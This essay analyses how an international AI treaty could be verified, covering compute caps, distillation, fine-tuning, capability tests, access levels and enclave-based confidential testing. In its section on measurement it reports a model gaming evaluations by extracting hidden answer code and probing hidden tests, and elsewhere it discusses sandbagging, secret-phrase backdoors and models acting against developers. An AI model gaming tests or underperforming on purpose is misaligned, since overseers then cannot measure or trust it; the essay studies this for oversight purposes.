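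In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) relays a warning from Pistillo and Villalobos that a developer could train a teacher model above a legal threshold, never release it, and market a student model that falls below it. A treaty that bans the large run itself would largely close this loophole, because inspectors could detect the teacher's training from chip-hours at a monitored site. But many models that could serve as teachers already exist. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and their draft allows people to keep using them.

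A distilled model can't learn much that its teacher can't do. So if a ban on larger models holds, distillation spreads existing abilities to more owners and smaller machines without raising the highest level anyone has reached. This spread matters less for a treaty against superintelligence than for one meant to keep most people from getting help with biological weapons.

When a student model is distilled from a teacher model, every compute record of the student's training run looks lawful. Inspectors could see from inference logs that the teacher had produced an unusual amount of text, but only if it ran at a monitored site. The student's training data would contain that text, but inspectors would still have to establish where it came from. Tests might show that the student is more capable than its compute would suggest, but not whether distillation or a better algorithm was the cause.

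### Improvement after the main training run

Ansari reports that fine-tuning, which adjusts a finished model's weights for particular tasks, typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in the original training. For a model trained at the draft's cap, that is under 10^22 FLOP, and the draft does not require monitoring of runs that small.

The improvement can be large for so little compute. The Epoch AI essay lists estimates that individual post-training methods usually improve a model as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would. For the first reasoning models, which developers trained to work through a problem before answering, the gain on some science and mathematics tests was equivalent to about a 10-fold increase. The two Qwen models fit this pattern. They were about equally capable before post-training, and the newer one was clearly ahead only in its reasoning version.

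The draft's limit on further training of existing models is harder to enforce than its limit on training new ones. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster the draft leaves unmonitored, would pass the further-training limit of 10^23 FLOP in about six months at 40% utilisation.

An owner can improve a model without training it, by letting it work longer on each problem, giving it better tools, or writing better instructions for it. The training compute and the fingerprint of the weights file stay the same. Logs at a monitored site might show longer answers, but an inspector would have to run the model with the new tools to find out what it can now do. However, Barnett (2026) suggests in *The Closing Window* that if reaching a dangerous level this way takes a great deal of inference, only large clusters could supply it, and inspectors would already be monitoring those.

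### Weights from someone else

A state that downloads, buys or steals a model has not trained it, so inspectors have no training run to find. Barnett estimates that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte. Sixteen H100s have 1.28 terabytes of memory in total, so such a model could run on a cluster of that size, which would go unmonitored under the draft treaty.

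At a monitored site, inspectors could compare a running model's fingerprint with the fingerprints of known models. Even slight retraining breaks the match, so they would have to stop every model that is not on a list of permitted ones. Compute records and model tests do not help with a copy on a hidden cluster, because inspectors do not know there is anything to test. To find it, they would depend on informants and intelligence agencies.

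A promise to delete the model would be hard to verify. Developers keep many copies of the weights on different chips while training a large model, and they save checkpoints throughout. A developer could also extract weights from supposedly secure hardware more easily than an outsider could, because it has the hardware. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem and concludes that governments need to act before a sufficiently dangerous model exists.

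### Setting, lowering and extending the cap

Supporters of compute limits know about these gaps. Scher and colleagues set their cap low partly as a buffer against better algorithms. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about three times the permitted compute, so developers could train a model of that quality within the cap after one year if efficiency improves by 3× annually, or after about seven months at 6×. The buffer lasts longer if only far more capable models are dangerous. Ansari cites Puri's warning that thresholds low enough to stop attacks using small models would disrupt much harmless academic and business work.

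Negotiators could instead lower the cap every year. If the compute needed to reach a given ability falls sixfold each year, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would have to drop to 2.8×10^22 after two years and 4.6×10^21 after three to hold ability constant. The three-year cap would be below the level at which the draft treaty begins to monitor training.

The maximum size of an unmonitored cluster would have to shrink at the same rate. A limit of 16 H100s would fall to 1.8 after two years at 3× per year, or to 0.44 at 6×, which by Baker and colleagues' conversion is little more than one high-end gaming card. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try. Barnett expects that controlling AI through compute will become infeasible by the time a single consumer chip can train a dangerous model. A falling cap also doesn't restrict models that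 parties trained lawfully in earlier years.

Any schedule depends on guessing the rate correctly. If the treaty assumes 3× a year and the true figure is 6×, the cap is four times too high after two years. The draft lets the head of its technical body change thresholds immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the United States and China both agree to keep it. Someone must first notice that models have improved faster than expected, so the draft provides for tests of models trained with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Keeping the cap up to date requires such tests, even though inspectors can check compliance with it without testing a model.

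The total could also include distillation and later training. The draft already counts any computation that adjusts a model's weights, including fine-tuning. Generating text with a teacher model to train a student adjusts no weights, so it appears to fall outside that definition. The definition could easily be extended to cover it. A teacher with 100 billion weights performs about 2×10^23 operations to generate a trillion tokens, a fifth of the cap. A stricter rule would add the compute used to train the teacher, which would put every student of an over-limit model over the limit too. Either rule would make clear what developers must report, but inspectors would still have to prove where the training text came from if a developer lied.

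### Restricting research as well

The draft treaty also bans research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or weaken verification. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments could check such a ban. Scher and Barnett both work at MIRI and helped write the draft, so these assessments come from people who favour a halt.

Inspectors cannot rely on finding the chips. An earlier study by Barnett found that developers had worked out about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing capacity than eight H100s provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need more compute to find out which are worth using. The number of people able to advance the frontier is also small, probably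 in the tens of thousands.

Scher lists 28 candidate mechanisms, and most are ways to examine people, code or records. Governments could interview researchers, reward whistleblowers, station auditors inside companies or require advance registration of research plans. AI systems could check a company's code and report only whether it breaks the rules. Some of these mechanisms have precedents. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a party demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, though no party has used that right.

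Three of the mechanisms depend directly on examining models:

- Outside evaluators could test models for unexplained jumps in ability. This needs query access, and Scher regards a surprising score as grounds for investigation rather than proof of a violation.
- Monitored chips could run only approved models. A machine would have to identify the weights, and someone would have to decide beforehand which models are safe to approve.
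- A treaty could forbid models that are good at AI research. Scher's example limits computer code to 5% of the training data and sets a maximum score on research tests. Evaluators would probably fine-tune the model to bring out its full ability, so they would need a way to alter a copy of the weights.

None of the three requires inspectors to take a copy away. Reviewing the code of large training runs looks more useful than any of them for catching better algorithms. Someone who discovers a new method in secret will want a large cluster to exploit it, and the largest clusters are the ones inspectors monitor. Inspectors could spot the method in the training code, but they would miss it if the whole project stayed on hidden chips.

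Scher guesses that a legal ban would cut research effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, and calls the figure speculative. A drop that large would matter more than the exact cap. Suppose effort fell to a tenth and the yearly efficiency gain, measured in orders of magnitude, fell in proportion. A gain of 6× a year would become about 1.2×. After two years, a 10^24 FLOP run would be equivalent to a run of 1.4×10^24 FLOP at the start of the ban, instead of 3.6×10^25. The low cap would then remain effective for many years.

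That result holds only while AI research needs human researchers. Once AI systems can do the work themselves, a party could replace the people inspectors planned to interview with copies of a capable model running on a hidden cluster. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem for this reason, and is unsure how easily countries could verify a research ban. The case for combining a compute limit with a research ban is therefore strongest if the treaty takes effect before such models exist. Afterwards, a party could break the research ban by running someone else's model weights on a cluster too small for inspectors to find.

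## Limits on capability: why the model must be run, and how much access the test needs

A capability limit applies to what a finished model can do, however its owner obtained it, so developers can't get around it with better algorithms, distillation or further training, as they can with a compute cap. But inspectors can't check compliance from chips and records alone. Someone has to run the model, and the result depends a great deal on how they run it.

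### The parts of a capability clause

The sample capability clause limits how much a model may help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Before anyone could enforce it, negotiators would have to agree on the ability to be tested, the test, the maximum score allowed, how hard testers may try to bring the ability out (elicitation), and which models to test and when.

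Naming the ability includes deciding what the test is for. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists purposes that range from comparing systems and tracking progress to assuring people that a system is safe. These purposes can require different tests, because a fair comparison puts every model under the same conditions, while a safety check should give each model the conditions in which it does best.

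Testers cannot let volunteers build a weapon with a model's help, so they mostly use harmless stand-ins, such as questions about errors in laboratory protocols. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI used such tests to estimate the worst that anyone could do with gpt-oss, the company's open model. They trained a version to be as capable as possible in biology. It did very well on written questions that required expertise but was worse than human experts at finding errors in protocols. Whether it counts as an expert assistant under a treaty therefore depends on which of these tests the treaty names.

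Setting the maximum score raises a similar problem. Human experts scored about 20% on one biology test, 54% on another and 80% on a third, and the researchers calculated the expert score differently each time. A treaty limit of 50% on every test would be lenient on the first and strict on the third.

Elicitation matters most visibly when a model refuses to answer. The released gpt-oss scored zero on the test where experts scored 20%, because it declined the questions. After further training, partly to stop it refusing, it scored above the experts. If a treaty set its limit at the experts' score, the released model would comply, even though a skilled team with the weights could retrain it to exceed that limit.

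*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes one developer's rule that testers should match their effort to the access users will have, and should include further training if the developer will publish the weights. A treaty party always has the weights of its own models. If negotiators want to limit the party itself, and not just the public who use its products, then by the same reasoning every test should include further training.

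The sample clause covers use inside a company, so testing has to come before the developer's own staff start using the model. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) warn in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that even this may be too late for a model that acts against its developers' wishes, because it could do harm during training. Charnock and colleagues also note that a developer may alter a model so much during a long evaluation that the version tested no longer resembles the one released. A treaty would have to specify how much a model may change before it needs a new test. Because fine-tuning takes little compute, developers can produce new versions much faster than inspectors can examine them.

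### What training records can predict

Training records, which inspectors may be collecting anyway, can't fully replace the test. MIRI's *Summary* of the study by Scher and Thiergart calls training compute a useful but imperfect proxy for ability. For example, the newer of the two Qwen models did better than the older one with about a tenth of the compute.

Training data look more promising, since a model that has seen no virology should know little about it, but the evidence from gpt-oss is discouraging. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of text it took from several biology datasets for gpt-oss, but not for o4-mini, which did about equally well on general tests. Wallace and colleagues gave o4-mini the same training against refusals as gpt-oss and expected it to do better on biology, but it did not. This was one comparison of two models that may differ in other ways, and removing a subject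 altogether might have had more effect than halving the data. Still, an inspector who learned only that a developer had halved its biology data would know almost nothing new about what the model could do.

Records are more useful for deciding what to test. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers could tell evaluators what share of the training data concerns subjects with both harmless and harmful uses. Evaluators could then guess which abilities the model may have learned and design tests for them.

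Some negotiators may want to forbid developers from even training a model that would exceed the limit, which would require predicting its abilities before it exists. Companies' safety frameworks have tended to rely on warning signs. Testers look for a lesser ability that ought to appear before the dangerous one, and the developer keeps training larger models as long as testers don't find it. Barnett and Thiergart describe several ways this could fail. The dangerous ability might follow the lesser one before the next test, or both might appear together. A better method of using existing models could also raise both at once. They conclude that testers cannot reliably forecast the specific abilities of future models; the main evidence is therefore the finished model.

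### How the rules of measurement change the result

Even when testers have the finished model, they can get very different results from it, as two tests from 2026 show.

In June, METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what advanced models can do, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR calculated this by giving the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a full day.

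GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to find out what a hidden set of tests would check. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes raised it to more than 270 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours but also removed all the data on several long and informative tasks, so the 95% confidence interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust.

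ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the games, gives two headline scores for that model in September. The model scored 62.7% in the standard harness (the program connecting it to the games) and 99.9% in another harness, the Provider Adapter. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. ARC Prize also varied the model's reasoning effort, and scores across all the combinations ranged from 17.5% to 99.9%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that even with reasoning effort set to none, the model in the Provider Adapter beat its best score in the standard harness by 34 points.

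The last column below applies two invented treaty limits, a time horizon of 48 hours and an ARC-AGI-3 score of 80%.

| Model | Rule of measurement | Result | Under the invented limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Cheating counts as failure | 11.3 hours | Permitted |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Testers discard attempts that involve cheating | 71 hours | Forbidden |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Cheating counts as success | Over 270 hours | Forbidden |
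| GPT-6 Astra | Standard harness, maximum effort | 62.7% | Permitted |
| GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter, high effort | 99.9% | Forbidden |

A treaty would need to set these rules in advance, and the right rules depend on which ability it limits. METR usually scores cheating as a failure, which makes sense for programming, because a model that steals the answer has not written the program. But if the treaty limits hacking, a model that gets at files the testers tried to hide has shown some of the skill being tested, and scoring the attempt as a failure would be a mistake.

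ARC Prize reports both scores because one compares models under identical conditions and the other shows how well each model does with the features its developer built for it. A treaty limit mainly concerns the second. To measure it, inspectors need to know the developer's best set-up, which a developer facing a limit has no reason to volunteer. At present, developers have the opposite incentive because they want high scores. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued in July that the standard harness understated GPT-5.6 Sol's ability. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Two settings that OpenAI already used in its own products raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. Under a treaty limit, OpenAI would have reason to leave those settings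 off.

One remedy would be to require every test to use the strongest set-up the party uses anywhere in its products or research. Inspectors could compare the test set-up with what customers receive, but a party could still keep a better one secret.

When its own measurement failed, METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond existing models, based partly on other test results that OpenAI had shared and partly on the long-term trend. That judgment may well be right. Between rival states, however, the test results would come from the party under inspection, and a trend cannot rule out that a particular model is an exception.

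### Why a low score cannot prove compliance

A model's full ability is at least as high as the best score testers have obtained from it. If that score is above the treaty's limit, the party has broken the rule, but if it is below, the model's full ability may still be above the limit. More testing can raise the best score, but it cannot show that the model's full ability is within the limit.

Barnett and Thiergart's central argument against relying on tests is that tests can show that a model has an ability but provide little evidence that it lacks one. Testers have no principled way to tell whether they have brought out everything a model can do. An early set of tests found that GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, could exploit 5% of software flaws of one common type. When another team gave the same model better tools and instructions, it exploited 71% of the flaws on the first attempt and all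 of them when allowed several attempts. If a treaty had set its limit at 50%, the model would have appeared to be well below it after the first tests.

Even the lower bound holds only for work that resembles the test. A model that answers 60% of a set of cybersecurity questions will probably do about as well on further questions of the same kind, but a real attack is a different kind of task. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) explains how benchmarks can overstate or understate a model's ability. They make models look better than they are because they resemble the tasks that developers train on and leave out the complications of real work. But an agent may also fail for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested, such as a broken website or a check meant to keep out bots. People can fix such problems during a few long trials, but hardly during hundreds.

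The same paper distinguishes a model's average performance from the most it can achieve. Most benchmarks report the average, but a limit on dangerous abilities concerns the maximum, which depends heavily on the number of attempts. If a model fails a task 3,000 times in a row, testers can be 95% confident that it succeeds less than once in 1,000 attempts. But if the true rate were one in 2,000, testers would still have a 22% chance of seeing no successes, and an attacker who made 10,000 attempts could expect about five. These figures assume that the attacker uses the model in the same way as the testers. An attacker with a better method would have a different success rate, which the 3,000 failures don't measure.

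The number of attempts a test should allow therefore depends on the threat. Wallace and colleagues estimate that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of a set of professional hacking challenges. They think a well-equipped group could make that many attempts when searching published software for flaws, but that needing so many would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

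*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) argues from a formal model of testing that an AI model may also score below its ability without any sign of this in its behaviour.

If the danger is misuse by people, however, inspectors need to find only what an attacker could get out of the model, not everything it could ever do. Barnett and Thiergart accept that tests could in principle show this, provided the testers are better than the attackers. For example, testers might have a version without safety training, or be able to train the model further, while attackers have neither advantage. This could work against amateurs as long as the weights stay secret. It works much less well against a state, because the inspected party built the model, has the weights, and can keep trying for years after the inspectors leave.

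Even companies testing their own models have not settled how much elicitation effort is enough. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that there will always be some further way to improve a model's performance. To be cautious, testers could make a greater effort than any likely attacker would, but the paper describes that as probably excessive. One developer, whose framework is quoted in the review of safety frameworks, treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", and says it reassesses its tests as methods improve.

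Negotiators could avoid part of the problem by writing the test procedure into the rule. The treaty could forbid models that exceed the mark after an agreed number of attempts, with agreed tools and an agreed amount of further training, rather than all models that are able to do something. Wallace and colleagues similarly assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. Under such a rule, a party could prove compliance by passing a defined test. Whether passing makes the model safe would be a separate question, and the answer would change as people found better methods, so the treaty would need a margin below the truly dangerous level and a date for retesting. The jump from 5% to 71% suggests the margin may have to be wide enough to forbid many harmless models as well.

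### What each kind of access adds

The procedure also determines what testers must be able to do with the model.

| Access | What it adds | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the released version | Shows what ordinary users can get | Refusals and filters may hide an ability |
| Queries with safeguards off and reasoning visible | Helps separate a model that won't from one that can't | Results depend on which prompts and tools testers think of |
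| Further training by the evaluator | Can bring out dormant abilities and imitate what an owner could do | A failure may only mean that the training was poor |
| Access to internal computations | Finds problems that prompts miss, and may one day show that an ability is absent | The methods do not yet give thorough results for large models |

An evaluator who can only query the released version of a model may end up measuring its safeguards instead of its capabilities. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) says that companies usually don't share versions without safeguards. It therefore tested released models with multiple-choice chemistry questions that were innocuous enough for them to answer. The results set a minimum for what the models knew, which is useful for research but not enough for a treaty.

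Much of this uncertainty goes away if the developer provides a version that does not refuse and lets evaluators read the reasoning that the model writes before it answers, both of which are still forms of query access. Charnock and colleagues expect visible reasoning to help evaluators tell a refusal or a low-effort attempt from a real limit.

Evaluators can measure a model's behavior somewhat more precisely if they can also see the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. They can then estimate directly how often the model gives a particular answer, instead of asking many times and counting. This helps most with short answers.

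Further training shows instead what the model could do after someone had worked on it. Charnock and colleagues think it gives a more reliable estimate of the upper limit. The best evidence of how much it adds is the test of gpt-oss, where the gain depended on the subject. Scores rose substantially on many biology tests but hardly moved in hacking. On professional-level hacking challenges the gain was within the margin of error, and on the harder simulated networks every version scored zero unless the testers gave it hints.

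Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the removal of refusals and better web browsing. In the hacking tests, the original model had never refused, and browsing seldom helped. Developers can give an evaluator who has only query access a model that doesn't refuse, and at least part of the improvement in browsing. This result comes from a single model that had already gone through extensive training, and the researchers admit that their data were limited and their tools simple. They were also testing their own company's model before its release. With those reservations, the result suggests that a good version with safeguards off can show much of what further training would reveal.

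Further training also takes skill. Wallace and colleagues used OpenAI's own training software. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, point out that developers may spend weeks or months finding settings that work, so outside evaluators would do far better with the developer's code. Inspectors without that code might train the model poorly and mistake the poor result for a limit of the model.

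Casper and colleagues make the strongest case for examining a model's internals. They argue that a finite number of queries can't guarantee anything about a model without further assumptions, because there are far too many possible inputs. Evaluators with access to the internals can calculate how changes to an input would affect the output, and use this to guide their search for inputs that cause a failure. They may also find evidence that a model lacks the information it would need to behave in a certain way. For example, an auditor might worry that a model flatters users by adapting its answers to their politics. If nothing in the model's internal computations distinguishes a conservative user from a liberal one, that is better evidence that it doesn't do this than any number of sample conversations.

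This is the only kind of access that could lead to the upper bound a treaty needs, but it has not yet produced one. The political example concerns one simple piece of information, while helping to make a weapon draws on many kinds of knowledge and skill. Casper and colleagues describe the thorough analysis of large models as an open challenge. Today, an inspector with full access to the internals would still depend mostly on running the model and watching what it does.

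Evaluators could do all of this without a copy of the model through what Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access, an interface that allows any analysis, including further training, but prevents them from copying the weights. Such an interface is hard to make both flexible enough and secure, because evaluators could reconstruct the weights from some combinations of internal data. Between rival states, the test itself would also have to be confidential.

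Information from outside the model can improve each kind of test. If a developer shows evaluators its own test results and transcripts, they can concentrate on what the developer missed, and they may discover that a low score came from a badly designed test. These documents help evaluators find an ability, but they can't replace the test.

### The case for query access

The literature on audits sometimes undervalues query access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls it the minimum for an informative audit and lists reasons to prefer it where it suffices. It exposes less of the developer's property than deeper access does. It works the same way whatever the model's design, so a treaty's tests would not become obsolete when developers changed their architecture. It also shows the system's behaviour directly, whereas an analysis of internal computations has to be translated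 into a claim about behaviour, and that translation can go wrong.

The large swings in measured ability described above are also a reason to favour query access. Better tools and instructions raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 5% to 71%, and a different harness raised GPT-6 Astra's from 62.7% to 99.9%. Changing how cheating was scored changed GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon by a factor of more than twenty. The testers didn't have to alter the weights or look inside the model in any of these cases. An inspector with a limited budget would probably learn more from a month with the developer's best harness and a version of the model that doesn't refuse than from a month with the weights and ordinary prompts.

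Query access alone can also prove a violation. If a model exceeds the capability limit when inspectors query it, the party has broken the rule, and deeper access would add nothing except perhaps an explanation.

Queries alone may not show that a model is below the limit. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that queries often miss failures that only unusual inputs trigger, and a developer who knows the test can train the model to give acceptable answers to it. Testers also have to trust that the answers come from the right model. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving testers more access when the stakes are higher. In their scheme, queries and minimal information might be enough for a minor update, while a significant jump in ability calls for letting testers train the model further and see some of its internals. They reserve full access to internals for a few cases, including those where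 the decision to deploy depends on the test result, as it always does under a capability limit.

A graduated rule seems more workable than full access in every case. Inspectors could begin with queries and stop if the model exceeds the mark. If it stays far below the mark even with safeguards off and the best available tools, they might accept the result, especially for a small model. A score close to the mark would justify training the model further, since a modest improvement could push it over. How close the score must be would have to depend on how much further training has improved results in that subject, and there is little published evidence on this outside biology and hacking.

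### The access evaluators have now

Current practice falls well short of this. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outside evaluators can often only query the model, and only at the developer's discretion. Access to internals, source code and training data is rare. Evaluators also get little time. Charnock and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and the research organisation Apollo had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. That is enough time to run existing tests, but seldom enough to design new ones or repeat those that went wrong.

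The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, and treats at least 20 business days as suitable for most evaluations. It does not specify what model access is appropriate. Charnock and colleagues read three standards into its wording. The lowest is best practice, which they equate with queries and minimal information, and the highest is more innovative methods, which would include access to the model's internals.

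METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows what a cooperative developer may offer. OpenAI gave METR query access to the final model and to a version without safeguards, let it read the model's raw reasoning, and provided a guide to setting up OpenAI's harness. OpenAI also shared information about incidents inside the company. METR did not report being able to train the model further or examine its internals.

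In return, METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published. METR says the review, which it understood as a check for confidential material, did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that rested on non-public information. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

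A treaty could borrow much of the technical arrangement, which gives evaluators substantial access without releasing the weights. But it would need different terms, because an inspector who must get the inspected party's permission to report a violation cannot reassure anyone else. A state suspected of cheating also has more to hide than a developer that volunteers for testing.

### Models that nobody declares

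Inspectors can only test a model they know about. A party could submit a harmless model for testing and secretly use a stronger one. Baker and colleagues therefore treat testing as one part of verification, alongside the search for undeclared computing, and a capability limit needs both. Inspectors can use fingerprints to check that the party still uses the model it submitted, but not to rule out a second model.

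A capability limit requires somewhat different accounting from a compute cap. Inspectors need to match every large training run at a known site to a model they have tested, or to an explanation such as a failed experiment, but they don't need to measure exactly how much computation each declared run used. A month of unexplained work on ten thousand chips would be a serious gap even if every declared model had scored close to zero.

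To do this, inspectors have to decide which training runs are large enough to matter, because they cannot test every model. They need to estimate the least computation that could produce a model above the capability limit, so a treaty that limits capability still needs a compute threshold. Suppose the estimate is 10^25 FLOP. The example site with 10,000 chips would need 29 days for such a run. In the earlier calculation, under the most favourable assumptions, power readings could miss about 1.9×10^25 FLOP of hidden work there in a year, which is almost enough for two runs of this size.

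The estimate would soon be out of date. If training efficiency improves threefold a year, after two years a party could reach the same ability with about 1.1×10^24 FLOP, which would take the site a little over three days. The same power readings would then be consistent with about seventeen hidden runs. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, one run would take nineteen hours after two years. A capability limit holds up better than a compute cap against efficient new models that a party declares, because inspectors can test them, but it weakens as fast as a compute cap against undeclared models.

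If a model's weights were stolen or downloaded, inspectors have no training run to match to it. The same problem arises under a compute cap. Inspectors at monitored sites would therefore have to account for inference as well as training.

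## Testing a model without handing over its weights

Checking a capability limit means running the model, but a state has good reason not to give a rival the weights of its best model. Inspectors also have reason to keep their test questions secret. Harack (2026) points out in *AI Verification* that a test of what a model knows about biological weapons may itself contain dangerous knowledge, and that a developer who knows the questions can train a model to pass them. A confidential test has to hide the weights from the inspectors and the questions from the model's owner, and still produce a result that both sides believe.

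### One test, step by step

Suppose a treaty forbids models that score above 50% on a set of 500 secret questions. Researchers have tried confidential tests of this kind in *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) and *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026). A test combining elements of both could work as follows.

1. The owner computes a fingerprint of the weights and of the code that runs them, and gives it to the inspectors. After that, the owner can't swap in another model unnoticed.
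2. Both sides read the program that will run the test, approve it, and agree on what may leave the machine. Here that is only the word "pass" or "fail".
3. The protected machine starts up and produces a signed list of fingerprints of the software it has loaded. Each side compares the list with the software it approved, and sends nothing if they differ.
4. The owner encrypts the weights and the inspectors encrypt the questions, so that only this machine can decrypt them.
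5. The machine decrypts both and computes the fingerprint of the weights. If it differs from the one the owner gave the inspectors, the machine stops. Otherwise it puts the questions to the model and grades the answers.
6. The machine releases the result with a signed record containing the fingerprints of the model and the test. It then erases its memory and shuts down.

Both sides have to trust what the machine reports about its own software. For this, the two trials relied on an enclave, a protected area that manufacturers build into some chips. The manufacturer puts a secret number into each chip, which the chip uses to derive a key for signing messages. The manufacturer also publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip. The chip encrypts everything the enclave holds in working memory, using a temporary key that it destroys at the end, so even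 the computer's owner can't read the contents.

A list of fingerprints is useful only if people know which software each one identifies. Trask and colleagues therefore want developers to publish their source code and make sure it builds into the same file every time, so that anyone can rebuild the software and compare fingerprints.

Developers may want to hide parts of the code that runs their model, and inspectors may want to hide parts of their grading code. Trask and colleagues' method lets each side black out those parts. A tool then checks that the hidden code uses only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out of the machine. Inspectors therefore know that the model's code can't leak their questions, even though they don't learn how the model works.

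### Tying the tested model to the one in use

The signed record shows that a file with a certain fingerprint got a certain result. Inspectors still have to connect that file to the model the party trained and the model it uses.

To connect the tested model to its training, Scher and Thiergart suggest repeating parts of the training run, as inspectors might do under a compute limit, and comparing the fingerprint at the end with the tested model's. To connect it to the model customers use, Schnabl and colleagues extend the protection to the machines that serve customers. These machines download the test record from a public log, compute the fingerprint of the weights the owner loads, and shut down if the two don't match. Each answer then comes with a signed record linking it to the model and its test result.

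This works only on machines that follow the procedure, so it can't rule out a second model elsewhere. Where customers can already use a model, inspectors could also repeat the test questions and check whether it scores about as well as before. That is weaker evidence, because two different models can have similar scores, and repeating the test exposes the questions to the owner.

Any change to the weights changes the fingerprint, so inspectors can't use the fingerprint to tell a trivial change from an important one. Scher and Thiergart suggest secure audit trails that could show whether one model is a slightly changed version of another. Nobody has yet made these secure enough for a treaty, and even a small change to a model can matter a great deal.

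Schnabl and colleagues let an owner compress a model inside the protected machine, which signs a record that the smaller file came from the larger one. A test of the smaller version then replaces a test of the original. In their trial, the compressed model scored 51.4% on a general knowledge exam, while the full version scored 58.9% on different hardware and with different settings. Under a treaty limit of 55%, the compressed model would have passed and the full one would have failed. Part of the gap between the scores came from answers in the wrong format. Without those, the compressed model scored 57.4%. Under a treaty between rival states, inspectors should insist on testing the version in use.

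Even a perfect match between the tested and deployed weights doesn't prove that the test measured the model's full abilities. An owner could train a model to answer badly unless the prompt contains a secret phrase, then use that phrase in its own work. Scher and Thiergart treat deliberate underperformance, by developers or by models themselves, as a separate problem from authenticity.

### Two trials with protected chips

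Schnabl and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with 8 billion weights, in enclaves on Amazon's cloud. The enclaves could use only ordinary processors, not AI chips, and had little memory, so the researchers compressed the model to four bits per weight. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, summarising text and responding to toxic messages.

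The procedure worked, but slowly. The model produced 1.84 tokens per second in the enclave, which ran on an ordinary processor, and 202 on an AI chip without an enclave. At those speeds, 100,000 tokens take about fifteen hours instead of eight minutes. They cost $5.80 in the enclave, about 48 times the $0.12 they cost on the AI chip. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times compares an ordinary processor without an enclave to the AI chip, so it leaves out the enclave, which roughly doubled the cost. Schnabl and colleagues expected that AI chips with enclaves could bring the total down to about five times the normal cost.

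Trask and colleagues used such a chip, a single Nvidia H100 in Google's cloud, to test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's lighter models, whose weights were secret. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a US research organisation, ran one test with prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts came from a reserve that no model had ever processed and covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute ran another test with its own secret prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

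The paper puts the extra computation at under 5%, but that figure comes from Nvidia, not the trial. The paper reports no scores, so it is evidence about the procedure but doesn't show how safe the model is. Trask and colleagues believe the trial was the first of its kind to protect both one organisation's secret advanced model and another's secret benchmark. In a 2024 pilot, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic had used the same approach on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, with five rows of test data. Harack argues that the pilot's approach could be applied at scale today.

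The later trial suggests that this is optimistic for a treaty. The engineers found it too hard to run Gemini using only open-source functions, so AVERI knowingly accepted some code that it could not inspect. Outsiders could not rebuild the operating system exactly. Google owned the model and operated the computer, and its own services signed and verified the report on the machine's software, so it also carried out part of the check. A rival state probably wouldn't accept the uninspected code as AVERI did.

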